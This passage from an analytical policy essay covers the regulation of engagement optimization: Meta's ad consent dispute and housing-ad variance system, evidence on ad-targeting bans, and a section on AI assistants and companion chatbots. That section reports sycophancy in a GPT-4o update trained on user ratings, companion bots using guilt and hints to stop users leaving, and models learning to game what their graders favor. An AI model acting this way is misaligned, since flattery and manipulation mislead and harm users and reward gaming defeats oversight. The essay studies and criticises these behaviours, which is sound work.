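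BEUC has filed complaints against Meta since 2023, so it isn't neutral. Its best point is about the ad breaks, because a company with less data about a viewer doesn't have to interrupt that viewer. Meta might answer that the breaks make up for lost income. In the auction above, the winning ad was worth 3.2 cents with personal data and 2 cents without it. But the DMA requires an equivalent service, and it's hard to call a version with interruptions equivalent.

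The dispute was still unresolved in March 2026, when BEUC called on the Commission to impose periodic penalties. A joint action by national consumer authorities was also continuing, and Germany's highest civil court had asked the Court of Justice whether a company may call a service free when it makes money from users' data. The Digital Fairness Act, as proposed in November, wouldn't settle the dispute, because Article 12 doesn't restrict the use of adults' ordinary data.

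A consent rule works like a ban that each user can lift, so its effect depends on the order of the screens, the default setting and the wording. That is why three years of argument have been about button placement and hardly at all about the ad auction.

### Housing ads in the United States

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over its ads under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination based on race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. The two sides settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act then allowed.

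The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) combines a ban with a limit. The ban ended the use of Meta's Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads. The tool took an advertiser's list of customers and found similar people, so if the customers were mostly White, the new audience probably would be too. Meta had already changed what information the tool could use under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, but outside researchers still found demographic bias in the audiences it produced.

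The limit applies to delivery. Meta had to build a Variance Reduction System that compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is those who were shown this ad. The gap between them is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups and each share is a share of ad views, or impressions. In the hair product tests, Imana and colleagues estimated the eligible shares at 42% Black and 58% White. If 62% of the views go to Black users, the variance is ½ × (20% + 20%) = 20%. Meta would have to move a fifth of the views to close the gap.

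While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures this gap and raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular viewers. This resembles the changing penalty in constrained optimization, since it makes the ad less likely to win auctions for viewers in an overserved group and leaves the rest of the auction unchanged. Meta doesn't store users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

The ban and the limit are both needed, because delivery could still skew toward one group under the ban alone, as it did for the hair product. If only the limit applied, an advertiser could choose a mostly White audience, and the system would deliver the ad to a matching one.

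In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many ads had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted the choice. The table gives Guidehouse's figures for May to August 2024, from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance | Required, ads with at least 300 views | Achieved | Required, ads with over 1,000 views | Achieved |
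|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every threshold. Its margin on race had been much smaller in late 2023, when Guidehouse reported 81.3% against a requirement of 80.1%. Guidehouse's figures match Meta's exactly, but this mostly confirms Meta's arithmetic, because Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied.

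### Whether the limit opened up housing ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each for a day with a budget of $20. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabeled. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they used ads for other products, such as golf, insurance and university courses.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These figures slightly overstate the drop, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average of the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads were bound to look close to the baseline. Delivery still clearly changed, with the share of Black viewers for the hair product ad falling from at least 60% to about 44%.

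With Meta's system, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of the six hair product tests, both groups in the comparison saw less of the ad. A platform can satisfy a limit on the gap between groups by showing an ad to fewer people, which does little for someone looking for a home. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an ad's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. The lost reach and added cost therefore seem to come from how Meta built its system more than from the limit itself.

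The agreed measure has two other gaps. It counts views rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every ad equal weight, however many views it gets. The race threshold for ads with over 1,000 views lets 19% of them miss the 10% mark, and Meta may choose which. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads are distributed similarly, Meta could meet the threshold while leaving most views uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did.

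Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without published thresholds. When the researchers labeled the hair product as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55% to 60% of the views, close to the result without the system. The test was small, with one product and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding thresholds caused the different result for housing ads.

Court oversight of the settlement ran through June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. After that date, the agreement no longer required Meta to run the system or report on it. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so a return to skewed delivery could lead to a new lawsuit, but the plaintiffs would have to prove discrimination instead of showing that Meta had missed a threshold.

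Anyone who places an ad can check whether Meta still applies its targeting restrictions. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, which it updated in May 2026, bars advertisers of homes, jobs and financial products from using lookalike audiences, selecting by sex or postal code, or targeting a radius of less than 15 miles around an address. But advertisers never see the bid adjustments, so Meta could weaken the variance system without their noticing. The Justice Department's page on the case lists only five reviewer reports, and the last covers the period to August 2024.

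### What advertisers, creators and viewers lose and gain

YouTube provides the closest thing to a test of a ban on personalized ads for children. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission and New York State that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children, whoever was watching.

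Garrett Johnson and colleagues, in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed about 5,000 leading American channels and compared children's channels with the rest before and after the change. Children's channels produced 13% less content than they would have otherwise, and their views fell by 22%. Output and views also became more concentrated among the largest children's channels. This is good evidence that the settlement hurt smaller creators, but we can't attribute all of that harm to the change in ads. YouTube also switched off comments and notifications on the same videos, which would reduce views by itself. It also isn't obvious that children are worse off for watching less YouTube.

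In *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, Kircher and Foerderer studied Google's 2019 ban on targeted ads in Android games for children. After the ban, developers, especially young firms that depended on ads, released fewer updates with new features, but they did more work on the most popular and best-rated games.

For adults, the largest experiment tested a partial loss of data. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, a 2022 working paper by Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's system normally learns from purchases on the advertisers' own websites, but the experiment delivered ads to a random share of users without that data. Other users saw no ads from the campaign, so the researchers could count the customers the ads had actually brought in.

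Without the outside data, the median cost of gaining one customer would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. A shop with $10,000 to spend would get about 166 new customers instead of 228. Small advertisers appeared to lose the most.

Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the experiment was large and randomized, so the result is hard to dismiss. Its implications for a ban are less clear. Meta kept all the data from its own apps, so a full ban on profiling would remove more data than the experiment did. But the ads without outside data competed against ads that still had it. If every advertiser lost the data at once, none would have that disadvantage, and some of the customers lost by one shop would go to another.

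In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Aridor and colleagues studied online retailers and found that the click rate of Meta ads optimized for purchases fell by about 37%. They also found that retailers that had depended heavily on Meta lost revenue, mostly the smaller ones. Restricting data sharing between companies favors those that already have plenty of their own data. Apple didn't put its own advertising business under the same prompt, and France's competition authority fined the company €150 million in 2025 over the way it had applied the rule.

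The benefits are harder to measure than the costs, but they are real. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian and colleagues compared American postal areas with more and fewer iPhone users before and after Apple's change. Where the share of iPhone users was 10% higher, complaints of financial fraud fell by about 3% more, while other complaints didn't change significantly. Fraud complaints probably fell more in these areas because less personal data reached people who could misuse it. A ban on using profiles for ads might miss this benefit if companies could still collect the data.

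Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti found that products in targeted ads tended to cost more, and to come from lower-quality sellers, than alternatives from an ordinary web search. This weakens the claim that targeting finds people the best offers, but it doesn't show that a ban would improve what people buy, because untargeted ads might be no better.

The most disputed figure is how much revenue publishers would lose. In a 2019 Google experiment with 500 large publishers, removing tracking cookies from a random share of visits cut the revenue from those visits by 52% on average. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, who analyzed sales at one large American media company, found that a cookie raised revenue by only about 4%. The 52% is probably higher than the loss from a general ban, because advertisers in the experiment could move their money to visitors who still had cookies. The 4% comes from one company's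 ordinary sales data, so it may be too low for other publishers.

In theory, a ban on profiling could raise or lower publishers' revenue. The economists Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 2010 that precise targeting can leave too few bidders for each viewer. Suppose one advertiser would pay 3 cents to reach a runner and nothing for a gardener, and another the reverse. With profiles, each has no rival for its own audience and can win at a price close to zero. Without profiles, if there are equal numbers of runners and gardeners, both advertisers bid 1.5 cents for any viewer, so the winner pays 1.5 cents. The ads do less good because half reach the wrong person, but the publisher earns more. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO reported a similar result when it dropped tracking cookies in 2020 and its digital ad revenue rose by more than half in the first two months. It had also stopped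 paying many of the middlemen who traded its ads, which may explain much of the gain.

### The dispute over a full ban

A US bill that didn't pass, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022, would have banned nearly all ad targeting based on personal data, allowing only ads based on context or broad location. Members of the European Parliament who wanted a similar ban in the DSA got the two narrower bans instead.

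Supporters of a ban argue first that partial rules are easy to get around. Companies can design consent screens that steer people into agreeing, and models can infer sensitive traits from data that isn't listed as sensitive. A ban on all profiling would need neither consent screens nor a list of sensitive data, and it would remove one of the main reasons to collect the data.

They also argue that profiles let advertisers reach people at their weakest moments. In *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, Shahid (2026) rejects the popular comparison between Meta's settlement with the states and the 1998 tobacco settlement, which banned cigarette billboards. Billboards can't target individuals, but according to the states, Meta built profiles of its users and let advertisers use them to target particular people, including emotionally vulnerable minors. This is a strong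 argument for the bans on profiling minors and for the vulnerability rule that the Commission dropped, but a weaker one against showing adult runners ads for running shoes.

Small advertisers reply that they have the most to lose, and both the experiments with Meta's data and the studies of Apple's prompt point to larger losses for small firms. A national phone company can sell to almost anyone, but a maker of marathon shoes wastes most of its advertising budget if it can't find runners. Ads matched to context can replace part of what small firms lose, more easily for running shoes than for a product that nobody posts about. Small publishers and creators have a similar complaint, since the children's channels and games that suffered most were the ones without a large audience or another source of income.

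A full ban also wouldn't end discrimination. An apartment ad shown beside posts about golf would reach different people than one shown beside posts about hair care, even if the platform knew nothing about the readers. Correcting that skew requires estimating who sees the ad, which an overly broad ban could forbid. A lawmaker who wants both privacy and fair access to housing would have to exempt aggregate measurements like those in Meta's variance system. Context is also becoming more revealing, because people may tell an AI assistant things that no ad profile contains.

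The case for a ban is much stronger for children than for adults, because children can't judge what they are consenting to. A ban appears to somewhat reduce the supply of children's content from small producers, which a government could offset with subsidies. For adults, the studies support starting by cutting off data from outside the platform. This is known to raise advertisers' cost per customer by roughly a third, and it plausibly reduces fraud. No experiment has yet measured how much a ban on all profiling would add to either effect.

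## Engagement as a target for AI assistants and companion chatbots

Developers can reward an AI assistant for answers that users like or that bring them back. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the new version within days because of its *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them to please them.

### The GPT-4o update

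OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

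Changes that look harmless one at a time might cause harm together, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. The thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.3, and the memory change adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score because the model can now praise the user's earlier plans too.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
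|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 50% | 90% |
| Score with only the memory change | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Score with only the thumbs-up signal | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| **Score with both changes** | **0.95** | **0.97** |

A team that tested each change separately would approve both, but training on the combination would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them. But its report includes neither the real weights nor a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

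Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated behavior tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and usage patterns. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will do well on that measure whether or not its answers are good. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the test were also more likely to return daily, which would have made the flattering version look even better.

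After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behavior problems even if the A/B results were good. It did not promise to stop training on user ratings, which it called "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of short-term feedback. OpenAI therefore kept user approval as a target, but chose to measure it over a longer period and limit how it is pursued.

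In August 2025 the company went further, writing in a post, "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*). Two months later, according to the same New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal is compatible with the August statement, because someone can open ChatGPT every day for two minutes. But it gives teams a reason to prefer whatever brings people back, including a flattering model.

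Some users had wanted the flattery, or at least the warmth that came with it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A month later, it updated another model to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which encourages users to keep chatting. OpenAI doesn't explain how the model came to use such phrases, but they could result from a reward for continued conversation or from imitation of text from the web.

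### What developers put in their specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, each publish a specification, a written statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI last updated its specification, the Model Spec, in August 2026. Anthropic published the current version of its specification, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the section "No other objectives" forbids the model to "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals" beyond its instructions. The first example of such a goal is revenue for OpenAI. If someone short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the section commits the company to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for "revenue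 or non-beneficial time-on-site".

The word "non-beneficial" means that OpenAI may still optimize for time that benefits the user, so someone has to decide which time does. As in the model of impulsive and reflective viewers, session length isn't enough to tell, because an hour of tutoring and an hour of reassurance that the user can't stop asking for look the same in the usage data.

Another section, "Respect real-world ties", deals with emotional reliance. The model may not take part in a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI wants the model to offer to talk if a user mentions feeling lonely tonight, and gives "You are so special to me" as an example of what the model should not say.

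Both sections are hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override. OpenAI lists the rule against sycophancy among the defaults, which people can change, so a user who wants only praise can ask for it. A reasonable case for this is that an adult who asks the model to cheer them on before a marathon knows what they are getting, whereas the users of GPT-4o had not asked for that.

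Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should not flatter people or actively optimize for engagement or reliance. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve their own skills might not endorse the same reliance.

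The constitution also contains a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but it relies mainly on reasoning from principles (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Engagement is not among the hard constraints, so Claude has to weigh it against everything else that matters in a conversation.

### A prohibition, a consideration and a reward

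A recently divorced man might talk to an assistant every night for six weeks. A fixed rule might forbid the assistant from saying that it misses him or discouraging him from seeing friends. The assistant would have to obey the rule even if he asked for such messages and argued well that they help him. If the developer instead treats his reliance as one factor to weigh, the assistant has to judge whether tonight's conversation does him more good than harm. It might talk with him for an hour after a bad day in court, but on an ordinary evening suggest that he call his sister.

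The prohibition is easier to test, since a reader can usually tell whether a message broke it, but it covers only the behavior its drafters thought of. An assistant could obey both rules and still end each answer by hinting at something fascinating it could reveal next. The consideration covers that trick too, if the model judges honestly. That is a lot to assume, because the judgment comes from the same training that may have gone wrong. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being.

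A developer's written rule on engagement, whether a ban or a limit, doesn't show which reward the model was trained on. The clearest evidence is GPT-4o. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI's training still produced a sycophantic model. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it avoids tying the document to the exact training recipe. It also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec.

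Anthropic's text is closer to the reward because the company uses the constitution in training, including to rank the model's responses. Even so, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Other signals can still outweigh a ranking based on a good document, as they outweighed the main reward signal in the table above. A model might also learn to aim for whatever the ranking process favors, a tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured in versions of o3.

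A specification still helps assign responsibility. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Lawfare that without a published document, people can't always tell whether a developer intended bad behavior or made a mistake. OpenAI could not defend the flattery as a design choice because it had publicly said it wanted the opposite.

OpenAI's statement about time-on-site is a different kind of clause because it concerns the company's intentions in training as well as the model's conduct in a conversation. It comes closest in either document to banning engagement as a target. But it covers "model responses", not the measures OpenAI uses to choose between versions or the goals it sets for its staff.

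### Two answers to advertising

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began testing them in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. Under the company's stated principles, ads don't influence answers, advertisers can't see conversations, and users can turn off personalization. OpenAI also said that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It didn't show ads to users it believed were under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

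Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would look into the possible causes, while one with advertisers has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to increase how long people use the assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short.

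Advertising can give a company a reason to prefer a less efficient assistant, even if advertisers have no influence on its advice. Suppose an assistant shows an ad after every second answer and earns 4 cents each time. A tax question that takes ten answers brings in 20 cents. If a better model settles the question in four answers, the company earns only 8 cents, so anyone who chooses releases by revenue would favor the older model. With a flat monthly subscription, the better model brings in the same revenue and costs less to run.

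OpenAI's best reply is that most of its users pay nothing, and that ads can give them a better assistant than they would otherwise get. A student who can't afford a subscription gains little from an ad-free service that limits free use to a few messages. OpenAI can also say that people will leave an assistant they don't trust, so biased or padded answers would cost it more than they earn. This is plausible over several years, but a release test shows the revenue within two weeks, and a loss of trust may take far longer to appear.

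Each company argues for what suits its business. OpenAI has an enormous number of free users, who are expensive to serve. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less by refusing ads, and it promoted its refusal with commercials during the Super Bowl. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called those commercials dishonest because they showed ads inside a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI had ruled out.

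A company that refuses ads still has other reasons to pursue engagement. Subscribers who seldom open an app tend to cancel, so a subscription business also wants people to return. Developers who build on Claude pay by the amount of text it processes, so Anthropic earns more from longer outputs. Anthropic has removed the advertising incentive, which is an important one, while OpenAI has kept it and promised to resist it. Either company could later change its policy, and Anthropic has said it would explain why if it did.

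How the ads are selected also raises the earlier questions about profiling. In the first tests, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads. Keeping ads out of the answers limits their influence on the advice, but it doesn't limit how much the ad system can infer from months of private conversation.

### Laws on companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or emotional support. The companies behind them sell the relationship itself, so it is harder to distinguish serving users from hooking them than it is with an assistant that answers tax questions.

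China's rules on human-like AI services come closest to banning a target. The Cyberspace Administration of China first published them as a draft in December 2025. Under the draft, a provider may not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Because this restriction applies to the product's purpose, a company could break it before any user was harmed.

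Violations would be hard to prove, as they are under other wording based on purpose. A company that sets a goal for daily conversations per user can say it only wants to provide good companionship. The draft doesn't forbid engagement itself as a target.

Several provisions on the service's behavior support the general rule, and an inspector can check most of them by using the service. After two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to take a break. Emotional companions must give users an easy way to leave and may not obstruct them. Minors need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship.

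California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It restricts how companion chatbots behave but does not ban optimizing them for engagement. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is an AI and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

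An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater engagement, but legislators dropped this requirement before the final vote. A company can therefore comply with the law while training its chatbot to maximize the length of conversations, as long as the chatbot shows the required reminders. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also relies on reminders and a procedure for users at risk of suicide.

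Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. One of these was optimizing engagement in a way that overrode the required safety protections, so the clause limited how a chatbot could pursue engagement rather than banning engagement as a target.

The bill also combined its clause on engagement with a standard about effects, because "foreseeably capable" refers to what the chatbot might do and not what its makers intended. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. He had a point, since almost any language model can encourage something harmful if a teenager talks to it for long enough. The engagement clause alone would not have had that problem.

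The EU's AI Act deals with effects, and its prohibition on manipulative and exploitative systems could apply to a companion chatbot that makes people dependent through emotional cues. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines discuss such companion apps and give suicidal behavior as an example of the possible harm. But the prohibition requires significant harm, which makes the act a poor fit for most feeds and would probably also exclude mild dependence, however many users it affected.

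American courts may develop a rule about effects through product liability cases. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. Other families had already sued Character.AI, which ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. That decision did not change what the chatbot optimizes for with adults.

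OpenAI built a separate version of ChatGPT for younger users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes added parental controls and features to promote healthy use, and the company says its safeguards for minors include extra care with romantic or sexualized roleplay. ChatGPT moves people into this version automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates they are under 18. A wrong estimate matters less than it would under Character.AI's policy, because the user still has an assistant.

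### How much chatbots flatter people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the behavior that these rules address. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with people who had responded to similar requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 50% more often than the people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

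The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and said they were more willing to use it again. A developer optimizing for ratings or return visits would therefore have chosen the version that made the conflicts worse. However, the experiments were short, and people's stated willingness to apologize may differ from what they do.

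In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm false beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But users gave more thumbs-up clicks than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

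When users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted, their ratings were generally lower than average. This is a reason to ask people again after a week or a month, as OpenAI said it would try to do with long-term satisfaction. Asking again wouldn't work for false beliefs, because users who seemed to have adopted them kept giving good ratings. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how Claude is perceived, though the finding about ratings is unflattering to a company that collects them.

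### How companions respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a tactic to keep the person there, such as guilt, a question that demanded an answer, or a hint that the user was about to miss something. One app, designed to support well-being, did this in none of its farewells, so companion chatbots don't inevitably behave this way.

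In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, which makes this a clear example of engagement that has no value to the user. The same tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, particularly when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. A company that measured only session length would miss that effect.

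A narrow ban on using guilt to keep users from ending a chat would be easy to write and to check, and the Chinese draft's rule against obstructing users who want to leave comes close to one. But such a ban would leave the incentive to increase engagement in place, and a company might instead put more effort into making users want to start the next chat.

### Dependence after a month of use

The effects of longer use are less clear. In a 2025 study led by Cathy Fang, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and whether they discussed personal subjects. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The study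 therefore can't show that a ban on engagement optimization would have made anyone less lonely.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then ran trials with 3,532 people. Over a month of conversations, the relationship-seeking model became less appealing to people, but their signs of attachment to it grew. The conversations had no measurable benefit for psychological health. If this pattern holds outside the trials, a company could see steady or rising use from people who enjoy the product less and less.

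Other tests examine only the replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) used 368 prompts based on what people write about their relationships with chatbots to check whether models encouraged companionship or kept some distance. Models kept less distance when the user seemed more vulnerable. OpenAI's GPT5-mini kept more distance than the earlier o4-mini, but users complained that it was "colder". A developer who fixes the problem will probably have to accept a fall in some of its ratings.

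In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of its difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Such a large improvement within a few months suggests that the developer can control much of this behavior. But the figures come from OpenAI's own definitions and automated grading, and a good score on chosen test conversations doesn't show how the model behaves after weeks of nightly conversations.

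## Checking that a banned target is gone or a limit is kept

An inspector can check that a feed ignores watch time by changing that signal and looking for any change in the ranking, since a banned signal should have no effect. A limit, such as at most one harmful clip in 10,000, permits some harm, so the inspector has to estimate how much there is and compare the estimate with the threshold.

### Changing one signal and nothing else

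Let s be the banned signal, such as a viewer's recorded watch time, and let x stand for everything else that affects the ranking. The feed obeys the ban if

ranking(s, x) = ranking(s′, x)

for all values of s, s′ and x. Mathematicians call this property invariance. The cleanest test takes place on the company's own computers. An engineer freezes the model, the pool of posts and any random choices, and ranks the posts with a viewer's real record. The engineer then ranks them again with another viewer's watch times in its place.

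A single difference between the two lists proves that the signal matters. Matching lists prove much less. Suppose a leak changes 3% of such paired rankings. The chance that 100 independent pairs all match is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

so the test misses the leak about 5% of the time. A leak that changes one pair in a thousand would survive 100 pairs 90% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 pairs to bring that down to 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of pairs needed is 3 divided by the share of rankings the leak changes.

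The pairs also have to be independent. If they come from ten accounts tested ten times each, and the leak affects either all of an account's rankings or none, the 100 pairs provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The test then misses the leak 74% of the time. An inspector should spread the pairs across countries, ages and versions of the app.

A test that swaps one viewer's record can't detect every use of watch time. A chart of the most-watched clips would pass it, because one person's viewing hardly changes an average over millions of viewers. That result is correct under a law that bans using personal data, but too lenient under one that bans watch time as a target. To test for the target, the company has to shuffle everyone's watch times among the clips and rank the clips again, which outsiders can't do.

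### Targets that acted earlier

A feed can pass even the shuffled test and still favor whatever keeps people watching. Suppose a company trains its ranking model to predict watch time and then stops giving it viewing records. The model has already learned to recognize cliffhangers from the videos themselves, so it still ranks them first, whatever the records contain. Retraining on shuffled watch times would expose this, but it is expensive for a large model.

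The same is true of AI assistants. Deleting users' thumbs-up clicks after training would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people.

A company can also pursue a target through its release decisions or staff goals. Tests of the ranking can't detect this, so the inspector needs the company's records.

| Record | Sign that watch time is still a target |
|---|---|
| Training labels | A model learns to predict viewing time or something calculated from it |
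| Dated weights | Watch time has a positive weight at some stage, or regains one after an inspection |
| Experiment logs | Released versions tend to have more watch time than equally good rejected ones |
| Staff goals | Bonuses or quarterly goals depend on hours watched |

Experiment logs can help check whether watch time still influences which versions a company releases. Suppose a company made 40 releases, each a choice between two versions that did equally well on its official measure. If watch time played no part, the released version should have had the higher watch time about 20 times. Thirty or more would happen by chance only about once in 900 sets of 40 releases. This wouldn't prove that the company was secretly selecting for watch time, since some other quality it values may go along with longer viewing, but the company should be able to name that quality.

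Such checks are possible only if companies keep records. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, wants services to keep design logs and wants regulators to be able to assess "exposure and optimisation data" (EDRi, 2026). The European Commission can already order a large platform to preserve documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender until the end of that year.

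### Measuring a limit

To check a cap of one harmful clip in 10,000, an inspector might draw a random sample of 100,000 clips that viewers saw. If the service were exactly at the cap, the sample would contain about ten harmful clips. If both sides accept a 5% risk of error, the company can show that it is below the cap only if the sample contains four or fewer, and the regulator can show a breach only if it contains 16 or more.

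If reviewers find between five and 15 harmful clips, whoever has the burden of proof loses. A service with half the permitted harm would fail to prove compliance 56% of the time. If the regulator had to prove the breach, a service with 1.5 times the permitted harm would escape 57% of the time. Reviewing a million clips would almost always give the right verdict for both services, but reviewers would have to be very accurate. If they wrongly flagged one harmless clip in a thousand, they would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 100 harmful clips expected at the cap.

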